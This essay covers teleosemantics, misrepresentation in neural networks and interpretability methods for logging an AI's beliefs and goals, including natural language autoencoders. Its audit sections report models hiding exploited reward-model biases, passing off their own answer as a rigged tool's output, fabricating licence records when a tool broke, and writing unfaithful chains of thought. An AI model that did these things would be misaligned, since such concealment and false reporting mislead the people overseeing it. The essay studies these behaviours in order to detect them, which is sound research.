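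Cappelen and Dever discuss a milder case, in which a programmer sorting thousands of old bank loans mistakenly marks three reliable borrowers as "high risk". They consider two rules for what the network represents. The first is that it represents the property shared by all the cases with the same label, which would have to be *high risk or one of these three people*. The second is that it represents the property the labeller meant to mark, which is *high risk*. If we apply the second rule to the mislabelled cows, the state again represents *horse*, so its firings at cows are errors.

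If the training images had included no cows at night, training could not have discouraged the state from firing at them. The contents *horse* and *horse or cow at night* would have fitted every training image equally well. Fodor used cases like this to argue that selection leaves content undetermined. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for the properties that causally contribute to its success. On this view, the state's content is *horse*, because firing at horses lowered the loss and the added "or cow at night" contributed nothing.

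The reply leaves some ambiguity. The state presumably detected horses by responding to a certain outline, so the outline also played a causal role. If the state represents that outline, it makes no error when it responds to a cow at night with the same outline. Neander's account supports this reading, while Millikan's supports *horse* as the content, so the same dispute arises for networks when training takes the place of evolution.

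It is also unclear whether training selects anything as small as a single state. The loss depends on the whole network's output, so a state that fires at cows does not increase the loss if a later layer corrects for it. A network could even recognise objects perfectly using parts that respond to strange mixtures of things, if the mixtures cancel out. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, which puts some pressure on individual parts, but a part's effect on the loss depends on what the other parts do. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* adds that teleosemantics assigns contents within a system whose parts already use one another's states, and was not meant to explain how that organisation arises. A researcher therefore has to find out what later layers do with a state before asking what training selected it for.

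Networks are easier cases than animals in one respect. Critics doubt that evolution could have given anyone a concept of democracy, since democracy made no difference to our ancestors' survival. But a language model's training included a great deal of text about democracy and reinforced whatever helped the model predict it.

### What researchers would have to look at

Most interpretability research studies networks after training has finished. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published dialogue, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue that understanding a network also requires looking at its training. Their example is an image generator that receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, represents it as a horse, and cleans it up accordingly. Because the state that represents horses also activates for some cows, a researcher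 who looks for a state that activates when and only when there are horses will miss it. They may conclude that the state has several unrelated meanings, when it has one meaning and is sometimes wrong. To tell the difference, the researcher has to ask what training optimised the state to do.

Wentworth claims that selection, as an account of purpose, at least addresses misrepresentation, which methods based on correlation do not. He doesn't insist that it is the right account. The dialogue offers no procedure for working out what training optimised a particular state for. That would be hard in a large model, because millions of small adjustments affect each weight.

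A commenter on the dialogue replied that none of this is necessary, because wrong predictions are enough to explain error. Suppose someone's horse state fires at a cow in the dark, and they switch on a torch. If they expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, *horse or cow at night* fairly describes what the state meant. If they confidently expected a horse, they were wrong. The commenter adds that people can also be wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, though this has no obvious connection with survival.

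This is a good practical test, and researchers can run it on a finished network. The image generator drew a horse, which is strong evidence that its state meant *horse*. But the test explains what one internal state is about by relying on what other states are about. An expectation of brown fur is also an internal state, and we still have to explain why it is about brown fur and not about *brown fur or patches in bad light*. For a language model, the series of expectations ends with a prediction of the next token, which can be checked against the actual text. A classifier that outputs a single label makes no further predictions, so the test can't distinguish between the two readings of its state.

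Another commenter points out that researchers often find internal states with a sparse autoencoder, which has errors of its own. If a "cat" component also activates on raccoons, the model may be mistaking raccoons for cats, or the autoencoder may have identified the component slightly inaccurately.

### Optimisation and honesty

In *Teleosemantics!*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski summarizes teleosemantics as the view that a symbol means what it has been "optimized to accurately reflect". This explains why a map is about the land it shows, and not the reverse, since mapmakers adjust only the map to make the two match. Mutual information alone can't explain this because it is symmetric, so the land carries as much information about the map as the map carries about the land.

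Demski applies the idea to honesty. An honest speaker chooses words to match what they believe, while a liar chooses them to make the listener believe something else. Judging whether an AI is honest therefore requires knowing what shaped its answers. Chatbots are a difficult case because they are trained on human ratings, and raters can reward accuracy only when they recognise it. An answer that training favoured because it sounded right has not been optimised to reflect the facts, even if it happens to be true.

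Lies also cause trouble for the formula itself. A liar who says "the sun is green today" did not choose those words to reflect a green sun, but the words still mean that the sun is green. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski answers that a community maintains the meanings of words by correcting misuse and discouraging lies. A model's sentences would then get their meaning from the community, while its internal states get theirs from training, so a lie could show up as a mismatch between the two.

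Some safety projects need less theory. Research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and Demski suggests that the raw information may be what matters there. If a model's activations carry information about a dangerous fault, a warning based on them is useful whatever function those activations serve.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, talks like Davidson and would fool his family. But no process of selection or learning shaped Swampman's brain. If content depends on such a history, he has no beliefs and so can't be mistaken, which many people find hard to believe.

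Demski separates two meanings of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if some process in its past shaped it for a purpose. It is *structurally* optimised if assuming a purpose is a good way to predict its features, whatever its origin. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. If that is enough for content, his thoughts have meaning, but so does a cloud of gas whose particles briefly drift into the shape "1+1=2". James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, thinks the gas can be excluded because nothing in it produces or uses the symbol, whereas Swampman has mechanisms that do both.

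Defenders of historical theories of content usually accept the odd verdict that Swampman's states represent nothing. David Papineau argues that Swampman no more refutes teleosemantics than an imaginary liquid that behaves like water refutes the discovery that water is H₂O. Others say Swampman's states could soon acquire content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), following Nicholas Shea, applies this idea to artificial systems, whose states can come to represent things once the system learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure.

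An AI version of the case would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained model. (An ordinary copy is different because its weights result from the original's training.) The random model would behave exactly like the trained one, so anybody running it would need the same precautions. If its weights stayed fixed, it could acquire content by Shea's route only if adapting within a single conversation counts as learning. For predicting what a system will do, its structure is enough, and its history is useful mainly as evidence about that structure.

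But relying on structure alone brings back the disjunction problem. If a state means whatever purpose best predicts its features, then *horse or cow at night* predicts the firings better than *horse* does, and firing at a cow at night is once again not an error. In a comment on the post, Petersen says he would welcome a theory of function that didn't depend on history, but notes that philosophers have found it hard to derive what a thing is *supposed* to do from its structure alone.

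### Selected to track the world, or only text?

A language model's basic training rewards it for predicting text. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest reading this as the teleosemantic objection that nothing selected the models' states for tracking the world. They reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook will do better if it represents some physics.

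Many biological functions form chains like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, which lets the animals reach higher and richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene because of this whole chain of effects. A state that stands for Paris could similarly have the functions of responding to certain words, keeping track of a city and improving predictions. Its content includes the city if keeping track of the city helped to improve the predictions.

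The Othello network is a fairly clear case, since it used its record of the board to choose legal moves. But a board that exists only as a consequence of the rules isn't much of an outside world. In ordinary text, what writers say can differ from the facts. In the dialogue with Wentworth, Petersen observes that a model that outputs "the earth is flat" may be making no mistake by its own standards, since those may be the right words to predict. For a flat-earther's post, tracking the writer's opinions lowers the loss more than tracking the earth's actual shape. For a railway timetable or a weather report, the words mostly follow the facts. Training on both kinds of text should favour some states that track the world and others that track what people say about it, and a probe for "truth" could pick up either.

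### Functions from designers and users

All these versions of teleosemantics base a state's function on its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues against doing this for AI systems, because they are artefacts that people make and use for purposes. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even though its training mostly rewarded next-token prediction.

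Engineers don't know what most of a network's parts do, so they can't have intentions about them. The abstract compares these parts to the minerals in Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about this, but the abstract argues that forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the builders wanted. In the same way, whatever a network's part does that helps the system serve its users' purpose is that part's function. If its function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents that thing.

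This gives a neat answer in the case of the mislabelled cows. People use the network to find horses, and the state helps by firing in response to horses, so its content is *horse* and it is wrong when it fires in response to cows at night, whatever the labels said. The abstract's main argument is that this suits interpretability research, which usually aims to explain how well a model performs its current task.

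The account is less useful for finding out what a system takes to be true, because it makes the content of a state depend on how people use the system. If a farmer used the same network to count all large animals after dark, its firings at cows would become correct without any change inside it. Safety researchers worry most about systems that competently pursue something their users did not intend. If we judged by deployment function, we would class the internal states behind such behaviour as broken parts of a helpful assistant, which would hide how well they work. Petersen asked for states that can be wrong "by its own lights", meaning the system's, without relying on an outside interpreter, but deployment functions define error by our standards.

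### Externalism and grounding

Teleosemantics is a form of externalism, because it makes content depend on a system's history, which is not part of its present internal state. The best-known argument for externalism comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. When a person on Earth says "water", they refer to H₂O, while their double on Twin Earth, who matches them in every relevant internal respect, refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that what a word means is not determined solely by what is in the speaker's head.

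Cappelen and Dever argue that the same goes for machines, so a complete record of a network's weights and activations would leave out part of what its states mean. They compare looking for content in a network's computations to looking for the value of a banknote in its fibres. Their main example is SmartCredit, an invented network that refuses a woman called Lucie a mortgage because she is "high risk". To explain why the output means that, they adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and this chain of use connects later speakers to the person named, even if they know almost nothing about that person. SmartCredit never took part in a naming, so Cappelen and Dever give training the role that naming plays in Kripke's theory. SmartCredit's outputs mean *high risk* because, during training, they were scored against cases that people had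 labelled "high risk".

The scoring formula could then affect the content. Suppose a network assigns a high-risk applicant a 0.1% chance of being high risk instead of 1%. Log-loss, a common formula, penalizes the 0.1% estimate 50% more than the 1% estimate, while the Brier score penalizes it less than 2% more. Networks trained with these formulas will make different mistakes, and Cappelen and Dever allow that the networks might represent different properties. To decide such cases, they recommend whichever theory of content would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge.

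Cappelen and Dever's banknote comparison fits SmartCredit's outputs better than it fits internal states. Nobody labels the states in the middle of a network. Researchers had to look inside the network to find which state tracks a disc in Othello, and they could not have learned this from the game's history. Cappelen and Dever concede that internal states may partly determine content. It is reasonable to study a network's internals to find which state carries the content and what the network does with it, and to use history and surroundings to help determine what that state is about.

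Externalism also sharpens the grounding problem, the question of how a system that has only ever received text could refer to anything outside it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some language models trained only on text can refer to things in the world. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and take the central one to be referential grounding, which depends on causal and historical relations to the things referred to. Training on human feedback strengthens it, though they think that some models achieve it in limited domains without such training. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises their case. Teleosemantics suggests why feedback might matter. When raters check answers against the facts, training selects partly for matching the facts. As with the night cows, this holds only to the extent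 that the raters are right.

Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether grounded models understand language. Even if grounding isn't evidence of understanding, it matters for safety because it bears on whether a model's internal state is about actual wars or only the word "war".

Chalmers treats externalism as a manageable difficulty for his plan to identify a system's attitudes. He replies that computational interpretation can include the relevant facts about the environment, although it may be unclear which facts are relevant, and some may be unknown. Another option is to rely on narrow content alone, the part of content that depends only on a system's internal states. The doubles on Earth and Twin Earth share narrow content, which is enough to predict that both will go to the tap when thirsty. When facts about the environment are missing, he suggests replacing words like "water"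 with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" as a compromise.

These replies deal well with Twin Earth, where the doubles behave alike and an interpreter loses little by ignoring the chemistry, but less well with the cow in the dark field. "The clear liquid around here" can be false of something only if one part of the description already means *clear* and another means *liquid*, and the state that stands for *clear* might equally stand for *clear, or cloudy in dim light*. The interpreter still needs a way to decide which of that state's firings are mistakes, whether from the system's training, its later predictions or how people use it.

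## Attitudes to propositions, and logging an AI's thoughts

To read a model's thoughts, we need to know what its states stand for, which proposition they express, and what attitude the model takes to that proposition. If one active state stands for *kill* and another for *humans*, the model could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, and it could hold either as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

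Propositional interpretability has to tell such states apart in less dramatic cases too. Chalmers contrasts a system that believes a certain group of people is often denied loans with one that has this as its goal.

### Occurrent, dispositional and generalized attitudes

People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. Philosophers call this belief dispositional, because a person can have it while it is inactive. An occurrent attitude is one that is active now, such as a judgment someone is making. Chalmers places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. A tool that reads activations can therefore miss a goal that the model would adopt only in circumstances that haven't come up yet.

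Attitudes also come in degrees. Credence is the numerical version of belief, so someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a credence of 0.25 in *it will rain*. The numerical version of desire is called utility, though it may only measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another.

Whether an AI system can really believe or want anything depends on the standards for belief, which are a separate question. One of Chalmers's two ways of postponing that question is to speak of generalized attitudes, which are defined by their role alone, so that even a thermostat can have them. Their contents don't have to be like sentences. A mouse's inner map of a maze, for example, can be accurate or inaccurate. Chalmers expects that researchers will also have to invent new categories of attitude.

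The second is the prefix "quasi-", which Chalmers applies to any system whose behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. For example, a chatbot that switches to short words and simple examples may quasi-believe that it is talking to a child. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it does not specify which internal state to look for.

Congdon objects that the prefix "quasi-" applies too easily. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks back into questions, would quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. Congdon feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. That may be so, but the prefix can still be useful. We can predict very little from ELIZA's quasi-desire except that it will ask another question, while a language model's quasi-beliefs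 can help us predict what it will do across many tasks.

### What a thought log would contain

Chalmers would have a separate program write the thought log from the computational facts about a system. For a system playing chess, the log might contain these entries:

| Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system wins the game |
| Judgment, with credence 0.8 | If the queen moves to f8, the system will win |
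| Goal | The queen moves to f8 |
| Action | The queen moves to f8 |

The last two rows contain the same proposition, so a log of propositions alone would contain the same entry twice. It would also omit the 0.8, which shows that the system was taking a risk.

David Lewis suggested a similar format in 1974 for an imaginary man called Karl. Each entry would give an attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence expressing the proposition. Lewis didn't regard this as a practical task, since nobody has a complete physical description of a person. Researchers do have nearly complete access to an AI system's computations, but Chalmers warns that some of the system's propositions may not be expressible in any human language and might need a new notation.

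He would like to add reason logging and mechanism logging to the basic log. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. In the chess game, links would run from the goal of winning and the judgment about the queen to the goal of moving the queen. Mechanism logging would record which parts of the network were responsible for each attitude.

A complete log of an AI's attitudes may be impossible. Anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon, so the list of beliefs would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent (currently active) attitudes, recording only the most significant ones, or letting people search for attitudes that meet a given description. The first option leaves out inactive goals, the second needs a measure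 of significance, and the third finds only what somebody thought to search for. It is also unclear whether a log has one correct form.

### Methods from before 2025

In early 2025, Chalmers assessed the four most popular methods for reading an AI's thoughts. The experiments he discussed are now dated, but their failures explain what researchers have tried since. A method suitable for thought logging would have to find whole propositions, including ones nobody had anticipated, and identify the AI's attitude to each.

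Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a network stores a fact. In 2022 Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave that answer, then put the original activations back at different places to see which ones restored it. As expected, the last layer mattered most, followed by certain activations in a middle layer. When the researchers adjusted that middle layer, the model's answers placed the tower in Rome and recommended flying there to see it.

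The edit changed what the model wrote after certain words without giving it a general belief about where the tower was. When later researchers gave the edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Causal tracing deals with whole propositions, but each one needs its own set of experiments, so the method can't find anything unexpected. It also applies only to belief-like states.

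Probes can detect propositions too. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a statement such as *the chest contains the key* was true in a small imaginary world that a model had read about. The Othello probes did the same for statements about the squares of a board. But with a separate probe for each proposition, researchers can find only the propositions they have listed in advance.

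Feng and colleagues partly solved this in 2024 by using the fact that propositions are built from parts. One of their probes finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third works out which name goes with which country. The third probe works because when a model binds two items together, their activations share values in a particular part of activation space, the "binding subspace". If a text puts Greg in Italy and Maria in Peru, this probe picks out the two correct pairs from the four possible ones. A few probes can therefore cover many propositions, including combinations that nobody had listed. But researchers still have to choose the kinds of parts and the relation in advance, and they need to know the right answers to train the probes, which is much harder for the real world than for an invented one. It is also unclear how to extend the method to goals, since researchers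 have no independent record of a model's goals to train on.

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list. They are trained to rebuild an activation from a very large set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. In 2024 Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, as well as to other bridges, and when researchers amplified it, the model's replies kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. The units also left gaps, since only a little over half of London's boroughs had units of their own.

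These units are promising for logging concepts, because researchers can discover ones they weren't looking for. But there can't be a unit for every proposition, and Chalmers found no clear evidence of units for attitudes. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but it may have marked a habit rather than a thought about sycophancy, since a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. Anthropic is still developing the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that averages over a turn of conversation.

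The remaining method is to read the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, wrote one automatically before each answer. A chain of thought already consists of sentences, can contain surprises and often states goals and probabilities. It would be the best thought log available if it were accurate, but it leaves a lot out and is sometimes false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers cut a chain short or insert errors, and the model often gives the same answer anyway, so the answer didn't depend on those steps. In the other, they put a misleading hint in the question, and the model follows it without mentioning it. Experiments in 2025 were still finding such omissions.

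### From activations to sentences

More recent methods also produce sentences, but they work from the model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" They use activations from conversations they already know something about, for example that the model was instructed to talk about quantum mechanics, and reward the oracle for correct answers.

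Researchers can ask an oracle about any proposition or attitude, but they can train it only on facts they can check, and then have to hope that it does as well on the rest. Its answers also depend on the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built their own oracles with a simple training recipe and reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that rewording a question shifted scores by about ten percentage points. An oracle can also give an answer that the activation doesn't contain. In one test, they asked why a model had given a certain answer to a question about electronic locks, and the oracle invented an irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

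Their main subject, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need questions or known answers. Researchers adapt its two copies of the model in different ways. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design.

- The verbaliser, which writes the description, has instructions to describe a list of numbers, and the activation goes in where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a few short passages.
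- The reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation, keeps only the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a final adjustment learned in training.

If h is the original activation, z is the description and r(z) is the rebuilt activation, the loss that training reduces is

L = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. To make this easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

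FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here m is the average of all the activations. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these guesses brought the score to about 0.3–0.4. The researchers then trained the two parts together without the guesses. The reconstructor learned by ordinary error correction, while the verbaliser tried several descriptions and was reinforced for those that led to closer reconstructions. A penalty for drifting too far from its original style helped keep the text readable. For three Claude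 models, the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

To test whether a description had any connection with behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the start of a couplet, a line ending in "had to grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit, and the model did go on to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. Finally they added that direction to the model's activation at the line break:

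h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model. So the description picked out something the model used to choose its rhyme, though perhaps only part of what it used.

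### What auditors found

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to check its models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the autoencoders' descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. It is hard to see what question to an activation oracle would have produced the same clue.

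In another test, the researchers asked the model to do a calculation with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 as though the tool had produced it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Tracing how internal features affected the output, a separate method, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave the false report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. The timing of an entry in a thought log would help to distinguish a plan from a reaction.

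The hardest test was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented research about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had units for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that linked the habits.

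The verbaliser in this game was a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its information about the invented research could have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters a lot for a thought log, because an entry is supposed to record what was active at the time.

To measure how often a model suspected it was being tested, Anthropic's researchers took descriptions from 50 random points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if at least one description referred to a test. The 26% figure for coding problems is therefore the share of responses counted as test-aware, not the probability the model assigned to being tested. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found less awareness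 than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the sample skipped the few sentences where the model had said so.

When the researchers made test questions more realistic to check the measure, the signs of test awareness fell or stayed the same. The signs rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. The experiments are much better evidence that the state has a content, roughly *this looks like a test*, than that the model believes that content.

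The same difficulty affects a cleverer version of the rabbit experiment. Researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, and it gave odd numbers more often. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it can't simply have made certain words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The original behaviour was also fragile, and it didn't seem to recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

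### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Researchers call the invented details in these descriptions confabulation. Shown a text about Korean history, the verbaliser might name a source that the text never mentions. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and then looks for independent evidence.

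Better reconstruction won't necessarily fix this. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats. The reconstructor could learn the swap, and the loss would be the same. This is true of any reversible rule for swapping descriptions, because the reconstructor can reverse the rule that the verbaliser applies. So the loss is no lower for true descriptions than for a consistent code made of false ones. Whatever pushes the verbaliser towards true descriptions has to come from something else, such as the guesses used at the start of training and the penalty for drifting away from their style.

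The Alignment Forum post tested how much those first guesses matter by training two natural language autoencoders on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. But only 7.6% of the first one's claims were true of the text, down from 21% at the start of training, and only 0.7% of the second one's were. Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction, but falsehoods that help to identify an activation are harder to remove. Another version started from guesses that all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and that sentence soon disappeared.

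A description can identify an activation without explaining it. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description whose first half lists the apologetic words that triggered the activation, and whose second half is a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the reconstruction score. Chalnev found that descriptions from his version could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this mainly as a sign that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

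The rabbit experiment is the best reply to this worry, since changing a word in the description changed what the model did. But it was a separate intervention that didn't use the reconstruction score, and it tested only one detail of one description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested many more details, again for a Qwen model, by changing specific claims in the descriptions one at a time. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of those claims. The real figure is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but most of the score came from the general gist of the descriptions.

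Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts and found that the two parts developed private codes, in which false wording carried real information. A reconstructor trained separately couldn't use the codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their Claude versions and found little sign of them, since rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. So private codes can develop, but there is little evidence of them in large models so far.

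Dingeto's remedy is to change how the model under study is trained. Extra components reward it for keeping chosen information in a form that a simple probe can read, and the probe can then check the descriptions. In a small language model, the probe rated a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. The method works only for information chosen in advance, so it cannot check unexpected findings.

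Another approach is to reward truth directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded claims that were true of the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims about the text, so it can't directly check claims about what the model was thinking.

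Researchers can also mistake good guesses about the text for readings of the model. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that methods of this kind can pass popular tests without any access to the model's internals. With this in mind, Bazzani and Mossing designed tests that asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a writer's age or the period of a book. It usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the descriptions contained something it couldn't work out by reading. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so these tests wouldn't work for a model of that kind.

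### How close this comes to a thought log

| Method | Whole propositions | Unforeseen ones | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Yes, one at a time | No | Belief-like only |
| Probes with binding | Yes, in preset forms | New combinations of preset parts | Belief-like only |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mostly concepts | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Chains of thought | Yes | Yes | Often stated, sometimes falsely |
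| Activation oracles | Yes | Only in answer to a question | If asked, but unreliably |
| Natural language autoencoders | Yes | Yes | Sometimes stated, hard to check |

Natural language autoencoders come closest to what Chalmers wanted, because they find propositions in the model's internals that nobody anticipated. But their training doesn't require them to distinguish a goal from a belief or a supposition. When a description mentions an intention, the word may come from the verbaliser's style, since its first training examples described what a model "must be thinking about".

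Descriptions of activations are worse at giving reasons. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the correct option, then a last question with the mark next to a wrong one. If the model chose the wrong option, they removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed. They then asked a judge to work out from the description alone whether the mark had caused the mistake. After an early stage, more training and better designs didn't noticeably improve the results. One explanation is that an activation records what the model is representing but contains little information about what it would have done otherwise. If that is right, reason logging will need interventions as well as readings. This method can't do mechanism logging either, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

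Coverage is also a problem, because the Claude versions write about 500 tokens for each activation and read only one layer. Anthropic found it impractical to describe every point in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The choice of layer can also decide the result. In the auditing game, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Bazzani and Mossing's improved version reads many layers at once. They also trained a version that can describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations, so covering long transcripts takes less computation. Averaging helped reveal when a model had invented a record, because the signs were spread throughout the invented passage, but it hid a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

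The entries that matter most to safety are the hardest to check. Researchers could confirm the Russian case by finding the bad training examples, and they could confirm the motive in the auditing game because they had put it there themselves. Šekrst and Geld point out that for a model in ordinary use, researchers have no known answer against which to check its hidden goals. They can partly make up for this by creating situations in which they know the truth independently of the model. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without saying so. Some of the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". This is good evidence that the model represented the records as fake, and we know they were fake because the tool was broken. Its report was a lie only if the model also believed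 they were fake, which depends on what a state has to do, besides represent something, to count as a belief.

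## Belief

Whether the model that made up licence records *believed* they were fake depends partly on which account of belief is right.

### Two accounts of belief

On the representational account, someone believes a proposition if they have a stored internal state with that content, and the state plays the right part in their reasoning and action. Philosophers sometimes picture this as a "belief box". A sentence in the box can serve as a premise, while the same sentence in the "desire box" is a goal.

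On the dispositional account, to believe something is to be ready to act, speak and react in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle's 1949 example is a skater who believes that the ice is thin. The skater moves warily, warns other people and readily agrees that it is thin. On this account, a skater who is ready to do all this has the belief, however the brain produces the behavior.

Someone who holds the representational account will want to look inside the model for a mechanism like the one described in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which tags sentences as true or false, perhaps with a level of confidence, and helps determine what the model writes. Someone who holds the dispositional account will instead give the model many different tasks and look for a pattern in its answers. To find out what the model believes about the licence records, they might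 ask it to renew one of the licences and see whether it objects.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation, but they look inside models for practical reasons. A person's choice between bets can reveal their beliefs, since someone who thinks rain is more likely than snow will prefer a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows. A model can't collect the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would want one. In 2024 they also thought that a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, while researchers could read and edit every activation.

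### Credence, supposition and encoded truth

Economists have a way to make people report their credences honestly. They ask for a number x between 0 and 1, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Someone whose credence is p can expect to earn

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

The slope of this expression is 2(p − x), which is zero only when x = p, so reporting one's actual credence earns the most on average. With a credence of 0.7, the honest report earns 79 cents on average, and a claim of certainty earns 70 cents.

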